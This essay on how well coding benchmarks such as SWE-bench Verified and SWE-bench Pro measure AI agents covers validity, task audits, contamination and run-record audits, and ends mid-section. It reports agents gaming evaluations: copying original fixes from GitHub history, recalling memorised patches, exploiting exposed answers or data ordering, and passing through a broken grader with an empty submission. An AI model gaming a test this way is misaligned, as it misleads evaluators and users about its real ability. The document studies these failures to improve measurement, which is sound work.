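# How well public benchmarks measure AI agents, and what internal and leaked results add

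## What a benchmark score is supposed to show

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or a code editor. A coding agent takes a request in ordinary language, reads through a program's files, runs commands, changes the code and tests the result. Researchers and companies compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a new model, usually beside the scores of earlier models. They also run internal tests, and some of those results reach outsiders through company publications, evaluators with special access, or leaks.

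An agent consists of a model and the software around it, called the harness, so a test of an agent always tests both together. The harness gives the model instructions and tools, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output and sets limits on the model's work. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the AI developer Anthropic distinguishes this agent harness from the evaluation harness, which starts each task, records the steps and grades the outcome.

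### One task from start to finish

The best-known coding benchmark is SWE-bench (SWE stands for software engineering). Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from the records of GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users report faults there in "issues". People propose changes to the code in "pull requests", which a project's maintainers merge if they accept them. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each fix, and kept only the cases that installed and ran properly and in which at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

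For each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the complete code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. The average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, of which the human fix changes about 33, so much of the work is finding the code to change.

One of these tasks, requests-2317, concerns Requests, a library that Python programs use to fetch web pages. A user reported that when another program supplied the name of a web request's method, GET, as raw bytes, which Python writes as b'GET', the library converted it to text that included the b and the quotation marks. Servers don't support a method by that name, and the user got a "404 Not Found" error.

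*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes the full record of an agent working on this bug report. The agent ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released the year before. It searched for the file the user had named, found two copies and chose the one outside the build directory. It then searched that file for the faulty function and, at line 428, inserted a check that decodes the method name into ordinary text if it consists of bytes. To test the change, it wrote and ran a short script that sent a request with a bytes method. The request returned a success code, and the agent deleted the script and submitted its patch, which added three lines.

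The evaluation harness applies the patch and runs two groups of tests out of the agent's sight. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the fault is gone. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. A task counts as resolved only if the patch passes every test, as the patch for requests-2317 did. This agent resolved 286 of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks, a score of 12.47%, which was a record in 2024 but is very low by present standards.

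Passing the tests does not show that a patch is easy to maintain or free of side effects. The Requests project already had a function that did exactly what the agent's new lines did, and the maintainers' own fix used it. Yang and colleagues say that code that ignores such functions may be harder to maintain. In another run they published, the agent's patch for the code checker pylint also passed, but it may have side effects that the existing tests do not catch.

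A failing result can also misrepresent an agent's ability. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task that was nearly impossible because the hidden test required a warning with the exact wording programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not read. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for such problems, then worked with the benchmark's makers to release 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Later audits found faults in these tasks as well.

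### From an ability to a claim

A claim based on a benchmark score depends on which ability the benchmark is meant to measure, which tasks it uses to test that ability, and how it turns an agent's performance into a number. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims about a criterion, which one can measure directly, from claims about a construct, an abstract quality that one can only infer. The share of SWE-bench Verified's 500 issues that an agent resolves is a criterion, while skill at software engineering is a construct. The wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the more evidence the claim needs. The claim that an agent, in a particular harness, resolved 80% of SWE-bench Verified needs little evidence beyond an honest run, but the claim that it can do a software engineer's job needs a great deal more.

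A benchmark score can misrepresent an agent's ability when the tasks cover only a small part of it. Even when the tasks cover the ability well, the score can mislead if the tests are too strict or too lax, as described above, or if an agent finds a way to pass without using the ability under test. The harness also affects the score. When Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on a subset of 300 tasks and changed only the harness, the model resolved 11% with a plain command line and 18% with search and editing tools made for language models.

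Public leaderboards show larger differences. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found nine harnesses on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that had used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They resolved from 168 to 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points, whereas the top thirty entries were all within 8.8 points of each other. The harnesses don't account for the whole range, because the entries also differed in date and in how much effort the teams put in. Three submissions with the same model and nominally the same harness resolved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Still, entries that used different harnesses can't be used to rank models, and the maintainers of SWE-bench keep a separate leaderboard for comparing models directly.

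Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, breaks the same link. SWE-bench is exposed to it because the issues and fixes are public, and half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025). A model may therefore recall a fix that it could not have worked out. It is hard to tell how much this inflates scores. Liu and colleagues reasoned that memory should favour older tasks, but they found almost no correlation between a task's year and the success of the top ten systems (−0.069). This is weak reassurance, because Jimenez and colleagues assembled the whole set in 2023, and a model trained in 2025 could have been trained on every task. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the benchmark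 increasingly contaminated.

The most common problem in the last step, from score to claim, is saturation, when top systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. In the *SWE-bench Verified* ranking of 1 September 2026 by Vals AI, a testing company, the three best models scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the gap between second and third place is one task. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

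A benchmark becomes less able to distinguish between systems well before scores approach 100%. Liu and colleagues studied entries from 2023 to 2025, the best of which had resolved 79.2% of the 500 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed another 51, so they differed on only 164. The researchers also compared each of the top thirty with its neighbour in the ranking, task by task, and none of the 29 pairs differed by more than chance could explain. Harder tests delay this, though perhaps not for long. OpenAI reported that the best models' scores on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a later and harder benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

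### Four kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim based on it. The same benchmark can therefore be valid for a modest claim but not for a more ambitious one. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers have long had to measure things they cannot observe.

Content validity is the degree to which a benchmark's tasks represent everything a claim covers. SWE-bench Verified represents "can fix small, well-described bugs in popular Python projects" well but "can do software engineering" badly. Brand and Denain report that about 90% of its tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and that over 80% of its tasks come from five projects. The tasks rarely require designing a new system or making sense of a vague request.

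Criterion validity is how well a score agrees with a standard that people already trust. For a patch, an obvious standard is the judgement of the code's maintainers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic grading, and they judged many of them unfit to merge. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and those three account for 95 of its 500 tasks.

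Predictive validity is a form of criterion validity in which the standard is a future outcome, here how well the agent performs in use. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of coding benchmarks, cites research on 456,000 pull requests that agents wrote for real projects. Maintainers accepted between 35% and 64% of them, when headline scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 70%. The gap is suggestive, but the two figures come from different tasks, and maintainers also reject changes for reasons unrelated to quality. Nor does the gap show whether agents with higher scores get more of their work accepted, which would be more useful to know because a benchmark could overstate every agent by twenty points and still rank them correctly.

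Construct validity is the most demanding of these. It requires the score to reflect all of the intended ability and nothing else. If a SWE-bench score measured skill at software engineering, it would rise and fall with results on other engineering work, such as reviewing code, and would stay the same when only the harness changed. Yang and colleagues' experiment shows that the score changes with the harness.

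### How well benchmark makers defend their tests

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on current practice. It reviews 445 benchmarks for language models, drawn from 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut the articles to 2,189, and the language model GPT-4o mini screened out the plainly unsuitable ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and rejected 77. For each of the rest, they answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark claims to measure, where its tasks come from, how it scores them and what its makers conclude.

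Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those used a definition that other researchers would dispute. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles gave error margins or ran statistical tests when comparing models, so readers of the rest cannot tell whether one model's lead is real or due to chance. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure.

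Some of these answers depend on who reviewed the article. Most articles had one main reviewer, and where two people reviewed the same article (46 cases), their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A bigger problem is that little of the sample is relevant to agents. Code generation accounts for 5.7% of it, or about 25 benchmarks. Four in five benchmarks relied at least partly on matching the model's answer to a stored one, and patches are not graded that way. The conference sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including several that first appeared in blog posts and are now used for agents. The review's percentages should therefore not be assumed to hold for coding agents, even if its questions apply to them.

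Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, asked similar questions about nine coding benchmarks that appear in the developers' reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. One had too little documentation to analyse. The makers of only two of the other eight state outright which ability their benchmark measures, and seven of the eight have a pass rate as a main result. The study is small and preliminary, and one researcher did the reading with help from a language model. The researchers stress that they have not shown any benchmark to be invalid. They argue that nobody can judge whether a set of tasks covers an ability if the benchmark's makers have not named that ability.

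### Who can see a result, and who can check it

Everything so far assumes that outsiders can look at the tasks and the grading. Often they cannot, and results fall into four kinds accordingly.

| Kind of result | Who sees the tasks | Who sees the result | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone with access to the model and money for the run |
| Held-out test | The test's owner | Anyone, if the owner publishes it | The owner |
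| Internal metric | The developer | The developer, unless it publishes | The developer, and any evaluator it lets in |
| Leaked result | Usually only the developer | Whoever reads the leak | The developer |

Publishing a benchmark's tasks and results makes it easier to check. Liu and colleagues based their audit entirely on 254 published sets of task-by-task results, without running any models, and anyone can repeat their calculations. But publishing tasks raises the risk of contamination, so some test makers withhold tasks from developers and the public. SWE-bench Pro combines the two approaches, drawing its 1,865 tasks from 11 public repositories, 12 held-out ones and 18 that belong to companies. Outsiders cannot check the quality of withheld tasks, however. Berndt and colleagues had to drop one benchmark, FrontierCode, from part of their study because its tasks are not public.

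An internal metric is a measurement that a developer makes for its own use, whether or not it later publishes the result. Anthropic describes building such tests for its coding agent, Claude Code, first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, and later for habits such as over-engineering. It advises other teams to begin with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. Such tests can resemble actual work more closely than any public benchmark does, but the same company picks the tasks, runs the agent and decides whether to publish the results. A leaked result is an internal result that becomes public without the developer's permission. It has the advantage that the developer did not select it as advertising, but the leaker may have selected it for other reasons. Readers also seldom learn which model version, harness and tasks were used.

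### Who relies on the scores

Buyers use leaderboards to choose between models. If they take a gap of one task for a real difference, they may pay more for a model that is no better, or choose one that does worse on their own code. Investors may back a developer for a lead it does not have. A rival developer may rush its own release and cut testing short if it overrates a competitor, or respond late if it underrates one.

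For a company's safety team, an understated score can do more harm than an inflated one. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether a model was autonomous enough to count as a medium risk under its safety rules. Its GPT-4o model resolved 16% of the original tasks but 33.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified. Part of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that broken tasks had made the model seem less capable than it was. A team that trusted the lower score could have released a model with too few precautions.

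Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. Developers of those models have heavier duties, so a score that is too high can subject a developer to duties its model does not warrant, and one that is too low can exempt the developer of a dangerous model.

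## Task-by-task audits of coding benchmarks

In a task-by-task audit, reviewers read each task's issue, its hidden tests and the patches that agents wrote, and decide whether each patch was graded correctly. OpenAI carried out the two best-known audits of coding benchmarks in 2026. After the first, it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after the second audit.

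### The tasks that o3 kept failing

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, so it audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

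The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required a detail of the original fix that a correct solution did not need. For instance, the task pylint-4551 is to make a diagram-drawing tool take account of Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name fails with an import error. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for work that the agent had not been asked to do. The task sympy-18199 comes from a pull request that fixed three faults in one function of a mathematics library, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that fault and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other kinds of faults.

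The 59.4% is the faulty share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose for difficulty. Such a sample tends to contain more faulty tasks than the benchmark as a whole, because models fail tasks whose tests reject correct patches just as they fail hard ones. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the full 500, and that is a minimum because OpenAI did not examine the other 362. The audit also provides little evidence about tests that are too lax, because models pass them and the tasks seldom enter the sample. Brand and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, had earlier picked out the 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries solved, and they also reported some faulty tasks.

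In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked all 500 tasks for overly strict tests. They gave the issue and the tests to two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether every correct fix that a competent developer might write from the issue would pass. They counted a task as too strict only if both models answered no. On 206 tasks that earlier evidence had sorted into strict and sound, this method caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. On the full benchmark, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%.

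To check whether the flagged tests had rejected correct patches, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen those tests and regraded 2,186 failed patches from the top thirty leaderboard entries. After this change, 61% passed. Loosening any test lets some bad patches through, and when the researchers also loosened the tests for tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. The difference suggests that many of the patches rejected by the flagged tests were correct. However, the study isn't wholly independent of OpenAI, because some of the tasks used to check the method came from the company's 2024 review.

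### Models that remember the fix

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the hidden tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model guessed that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" of Django, a framework for building websites. Django 4.1 did add it, so the model was drawing on knowledge of the finished software.

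To see how far such knowledge went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 had the issue, the original fix and the tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. Another model judged how much information each answer added beyond what the questions had supplied, and OpenAI also checked for cases where GPT-5 had given too much away.

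All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2, given a task's number and a fragment of its description, wrote out the original fix, including the exact condition the fix added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's number, produced details of both the description and the fix, including line numbers. These examples are good evidence that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks in training, but weak evidence of how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI didn't publish the number of tasks each model could recall. A model may also remember a fix that it could have worked out anyway.

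In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give figures for both questions from tests of four other models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. They revealed each issue piece by piece, without the code, and had people judge whether a model's answers contained details it had not yet been given. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled part of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is more reliable because the higher one includes tasks on which a model merely named the right file or function, which anyone who knows Django well could sometimes guess from the description.

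The researchers then disguised the code by renaming its parts (QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordering functions, and rewriting passages without changing what they did. They also reworded the issues. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same changes did not lower scores on tasks from after the models' release, which suggests that they had not simply made the work harder. The models lost the benefit of familiarity with the code, which is broader than memory of the answers. More than four-fifths of the extra steps the agents took were for finding their way around the code, and the changes would slow down a human programmer who knew Django in the same way. The drop therefore probably overstates how much of the score comes from remembered fixes.

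### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February partly because models questioned the same way about its tasks showed fewer and milder cases of recall, and none produced a complete fix. The benchmark also gives agents more information, since people add a list of requirements and the names of new functions to each issue. Five months later, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

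OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review that began with an automated filter, which used the instructions, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks. Investigator agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them judge whether a detail was really missing or was one a programmer would infer. A researcher made the final decision, and this review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

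Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They formed a view from the instructions, the tests and the original fix before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarizes the two results as about 30% of tasks broken.

Most of the faults were of four types. Overly strict tests require a particular way of writing the fix. Underspecified instructions leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer. Misleading instructions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. Low-coverage tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about this last type. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation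 of the benchmark and advised developers to examine their results on it carefully.

Scale AI, which maintains SWE-bench Pro, published a repaired version in October. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on it, repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and removing 89. The total of 480 is nearly twice the number that OpenAI's engineers had judged broken, but the two counts cover different kinds of fault. In 247 of the 480 tasks, the defect was in the grading software or the agent's environment. The faults OpenAI was looking for, which were unstated requirements, contradictions and insufficient tests, account for 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark.

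| Audit | Tasks examined | Tasks found faulty | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Verified | 138 | 82 | 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, Verified (strict tests only) | 500 | 117 | 23% |
| OpenAI, Pro, agents and a researcher | 286 | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, Pro, engineers | 286 | 249 | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, Pro (strict tests only) | 731 | 258 | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues, Pro (repaired or dropped) | 731 | 480 | 66% |

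Scale AI's repairs also show that some of these faults had been causing agents to fail. One task asks for a scanner to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". No earlier run had solved this task, but once the engineers specified that ".app" should be removed, all five systems in the comparison solved it. On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of 642 tasks.

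### More passes than sound tasks

By the time of OpenAI's audit, models had already reached 80.3% on the original SWE-bench Pro, or 587 of 731 tasks. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, which leaves 482, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on tasks they considered broken. With the agents' count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56. The engineers never reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter let through, and any broken tasks among them would raise the minimum.

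The top model in Vals AI's September ranking for SWE-bench Verified scored 97.0%, passing 485 of 500 tasks. OpenAI had found 82 of those tasks faulty and said the faults made them extremely difficult or impossible. Even if the model passed all 418 other tasks, it must also have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones.

Lax tests explain some of the passes on SWE-bench Pro. Dan and colleagues describe a task that asks for a new cache, which stores recent results so a program doesn't have to repeat work. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores or returns anything passes. But the engineers listed low test coverage as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, lax tests would not explain at least 36 of its passes. On Verified, lax tests explain almost none of the passes, because 75 of the 82 faulty tasks had tests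 that were too strict or that went beyond the issue.

An agent can pass an overly strict test by remembering the original fix, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with edit_only, or by guessing. When a test requires one of several valid choices, an agent that follows the usual conventions will often make the same choice as the original programmer. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks whose tests required details that the issue did not specify, such as an exact error message or a fixed order, and nearly all the leading agents passed them anyway. Such a pass may reflect some real skill, since knowing a codebase's conventions is part of a programmer's job.

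On SWE-bench Pro, agents could also look up the answer. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it solved only 237 of those tasks when they blocked access to the site. The difference of 114 is about the size of the discrepancy to be explained. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories (records of past code changes). OpenAI doesn't describe the run behind the 80.3%, so we cannot tell whether the model in that run could also copy solutions.

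Finally, the auditors may have been wrong about some tasks. For error alone to explain the 105 passes, the engineers would have had to misjudge at least 42% of the tasks they called broken, which seems too high. When Scale AI's engineers checked 200 tasks that their own automated audits had flagged, they rejected the complaint in 45, or 22.5%. Errors at that rate would explain about half of the 105 passes. I don't think the evidence supports choosing a single cause, but the case for recall and good guesses is stronger on Verified than on Pro, where copying and lax tests could also explain the passes.

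### How the same faults raise and lower scores

In a separate audit, the company Datacurve compared the tests in SWE-bench Pro with those in DeepSWE, its own rival benchmark. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

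The effect of such errors depends on how good the agent is. Suppose the tests pass 76% of correct patches and 8.5% of wrong ones. If p is the share of tasks an agent really solves, its expected score is

0.76p + 0.085(1 − p) = 0.085 + 0.675p.

An agent that really solves 10% of the tasks would score about 15%, and one that solves 90% would score about 69%. The errors cancel out at a true solve rate of 26%, and scores are too high below that rate and too low above it. The errors also shrink differences between agents, so a true lead of ten points appears as less than seven.

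Under this model, even a perfect agent would score only 76%, but models have reached 80.3%. One possible explanation is that the sample of thirty tasks was small and may have contained more than its share of strict tests. The agents with the highest scores may also have remembered or copied fixes that satisfied those tests. Or the two percentages may be shares of all runs rather than of the correct and wrong patches separately, in which case the tests understated the agents' average score by 15.5 points. Datacurve also had a commercial reason to find more faults in SWE-bench Pro than in its own benchmark, and it relied on a language model's judgement to find them.

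There is evidence that the tests in SWE-bench Verified are also too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Aggarwal and Hu calculate that counting the patches that passed their loosened tests would add between 33 and 60 solved tasks to each of the top thirty entries. They also cite SWE-ABS, a study that strengthened the tests. About 20% of the patches that had originally passed then failed, and all thirty entries changed rank.

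Rankings aren't always affected in this way. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, removed tests with unstated requirements from SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark, and found that the ranking held, although scores on individual projects changed. Whether a ranking holds depends largely on how close the systems' scores are. On Verified, a system that gains 60 tasks rises 5.4 percentage points more than one that gains 33, and the top thirty entries in Liu and colleagues' study were all within 8.8 points of each other.

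### OpenAI's interest in the result

OpenAI sells coding agents and competes on both benchmarks. A developer can gain by discrediting a test on which its rivals do well. OpenAI's choice of tasks for the first audit could also have favoured the company, because it looked for faults in tasks that o3 had failed. If the benchmark's maintainers removed the faulty ones, o3's score would rise, while a rival that had passed some of them would gain less. Adding a random sample of the other 362 tasks would have made the audit more neutral and better at finding lax tests.

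Still, much of what OpenAI published did not serve its interests. Overly strict tests penalise every developer, its clearest example of a model using remembered details during a task was its own GPT-5.2, and it had to retract advice it had given five months earlier. Agreement from others is more persuasive. Scale AI had a benchmark to defend, yet it changed or dropped more tasks than OpenAI had called broken. Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University flagged 35% of SWE-bench Pro for overly strict tests alone. OpenAI's interest matters more for its evidence of contamination, because the company chose which examples to show. Chen and colleagues' results are strong evidence that models recall some tasks, but they don't show which developer's models benefit most.

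### Would an audit trail have caught the faults?

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, and what the makers did to limit leaks of the answers. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would also include a separate score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same rule for the internal benchmarks that companies quote when they launch a product.

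Three people rated every task in the review that produced SWE-bench Verified, but at least 82 faulty tasks got through. A record of that review would not have been enough to expose them, and anyone who read it in 2024 would have had more confidence in the scores.

A list of unstated requirements would have worked better. The tests for pylint-4551 use the name get_annotation, which does not appear in the issue, and a program can search for such mismatches. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) credits Ganhotra with identifying these "hidden naming contracts", in which the tests need a name that appears in neither the issue nor the existing code. Ding built a program that looks for unstated names, file paths and exact values. It found 92.9% of them in a check on fresh examples, and 89.2% of the items it reported were real. The SymPy task would be harder to catch, because its tests require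 unstated behaviour rather than just a name. Such a search would miss lax tests entirely, because they require too little.

Publishing such a list also creates a risk that the next generation of models will train on it. Scale AI's engineers faced a similar problem during their repairs. When a test checked incidental details of the original programmer's fix, they dropped the task, because stating the requirement would have given away the solution.

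Developers already disclose some of what they know about leaks. Ganhotra points to two examples. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, a note beside the SWE-bench Pro score says that labs have seen evidence of memorisation. In Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7, a footnote says that the company's checks flagged some of the problems. Both companies still reported the headline scores. A buyer can learn from such notes that a score may be too high, but not by how much.

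The second score would be the most useful part, but someone has to audit the tasks first. The model that passed 587 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks could have solved anywhere from 70% to 100% of the 482 tasks that the engineers didn't judge broken. It solved 338 of them if it passed all 249 of the tasks judged broken, and all 482 if it passed only 105 of the broken ones. The difference would matter a great deal to a buyer, but the published figures are compatible with either result. As Ganhotra notes, OpenAI released its overall finding but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone who had the model's task-by-task results could calculate the second score without running the model again.

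## What run records and repeated runs reveal

Someone has to read an agent's run record to learn how it earned its benchmark score. The record contains the agent's messages, the commands it ran, the files it opened and the output it received. An audit of the benchmark's tasks can find a faulty test, but it can't show how a particular agent got its score.

One task in SWE-bench Pro requires a new way of importing records into Open Library, an online book catalogue. Claude Opus 4.8 passed, but the run record shows that the agent found the original developers' solution in the project's public history and submitted the same files. The patch was correct, so nobody could have learned this from the patch alone. The pass therefore doesn't show whether the agent can write a solution itself, which is what users of the benchmark want to know.

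### When a shortcut makes a score misleading

The Open Library case comes from *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* by Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026). They use run records to check whether the benchmark left a shortcut open, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. If all three happened, the score is a misleading measure of the intended ability.

A shortcut in a task does not invalidate a score if the agent doesn't use it. In one task from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering work, the agent must write a fast program that matches the rows of two tables. The agent could read a folder containing the expected results, but it wrote its program without using them, so its score is valid. A score also needs no correction if the agent copies exposed answers but receives no credit for them.

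Shao and colleagues allow one exception, for broken graders. In a task from WildClawBench, another benchmark for agents, the agent had to summarise a book chapter, but it read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The grader's check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the grader still gave it full marks.

Where a fair comparison exists, the researchers measure the damage as a gap:

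G = score with the shortcut − score without it.

Scores run from 0 to 1. In one task, a program receives measurements of several variables and must work out which cause which. The software that produced the data happened to list every cause before its effects. A program that relied on this order scored 0.639, against 0.018 without it, so G = 0.621 and nearly all of the score came from the shortcut. The researchers built this case as a probe. The code looked like an ordinary modelling choice, and a reviewer who didn't know how the benchmark generated its data would have had no reason to object.

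### How often the records show a shortcut

Shao and colleagues applied their test to 2,385 run records from 15 benchmarks. Software picked out suspicious passages, GPT-5.5 judged whether each met the three conditions, and a further check confirmed that the evidence GPT-5.5 cited was in the record. On 53 records that people had labelled, the method caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones by mistake, so it probably misses more copied solutions than it wrongly flags genuine ones.

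The method flagged 431 of the 2,385 records, or 18%. But 331 of the flagged records come from one benchmark, Frontier Science, where agents often found the scientific paper behind a question and copied its solution. Across the other benchmarks, the method flagged 100 of 1,891 records, or about 5%.

The 67.0% rate for Frontier Science is a share of only the 494 runs that passed. Across all 960 attempts, agents passed with the help of a shortcut about a third of the time. AutoLab's rate is almost the same, at 24 of 36 tasks, but it measures how many tasks were open to abuse, not how many scores were wrong. It includes tasks whose shortcut the agent did not use, such as the one about matching tables.

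The sample is also uneven. For five of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, the researchers examined only records that already looked suspicious, which raises the rates. Only three of the 981 records from internal tests were positive, but outsiders can't check whether those tests are as clean as they appear. A team at Tencent, the Chinese technology company where several of the researchers work, ran the audit.

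The gaps are easier still to misread. Shao and colleagues report gaps of 0.45 to 1.00, which might suggest that benchmarks in general overstate agents by 45 points or more. The figures come from just five cases:

| Case | G |
|---|---|
| Empty submission in WildClawBench | 1.00 |
| Grading loophole in EdgeBench, reported by its makers | 0.859 |
| Feedback that revealed hidden targets in EdgeBench, reported by its makers | 0.835 |
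| Causes listed before effects (constructed probe) | 0.621 |
| Source papers in Frontier Science | 0.447 |

These cases all had a serious fault that someone had found and a comparison score, so they are not a random sample. Each gap also applies only to the affected runs. If agents used a shortcut in 5% of runs and gained 0.6 each time, the benchmark's overall score would rise by 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, or three points. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two models with close scores, but far less than 45 points.

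*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) counts a recorded pass as trustworthy only if the benchmark's grader gives the same result when run again, the answer can be traced to work in the record, the agent made no seriously false claim about its work, and five repeated runs give the same result. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks agents carry out by typing commands in a terminal, 76 of 180 did.

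The other passes should not be called fraudulent. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason for rejection was that repeated runs gave different results, which happened with 68 of the 180 passes. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol failed the tracing check on 12 of its 18 passes because the record contained no computation that produced the answer. The researchers don't treat that as proof of intent to cheat, and a model may have worked out some values in reasoning that the record leaves out.

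### Two experiments with a built-in comparison

Auditors of existing benchmarks seldom have a score without the shortcut to compare with. Two experiments from 2026 supply one by design.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 30 complete programs, from a parser for a simple data format to the core of an operating system. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature. A held-out set, which the agent never saw, checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a held-out test combines all three in one query. The specification required the features to work together, and a reference program passed both sets. The measure is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed.

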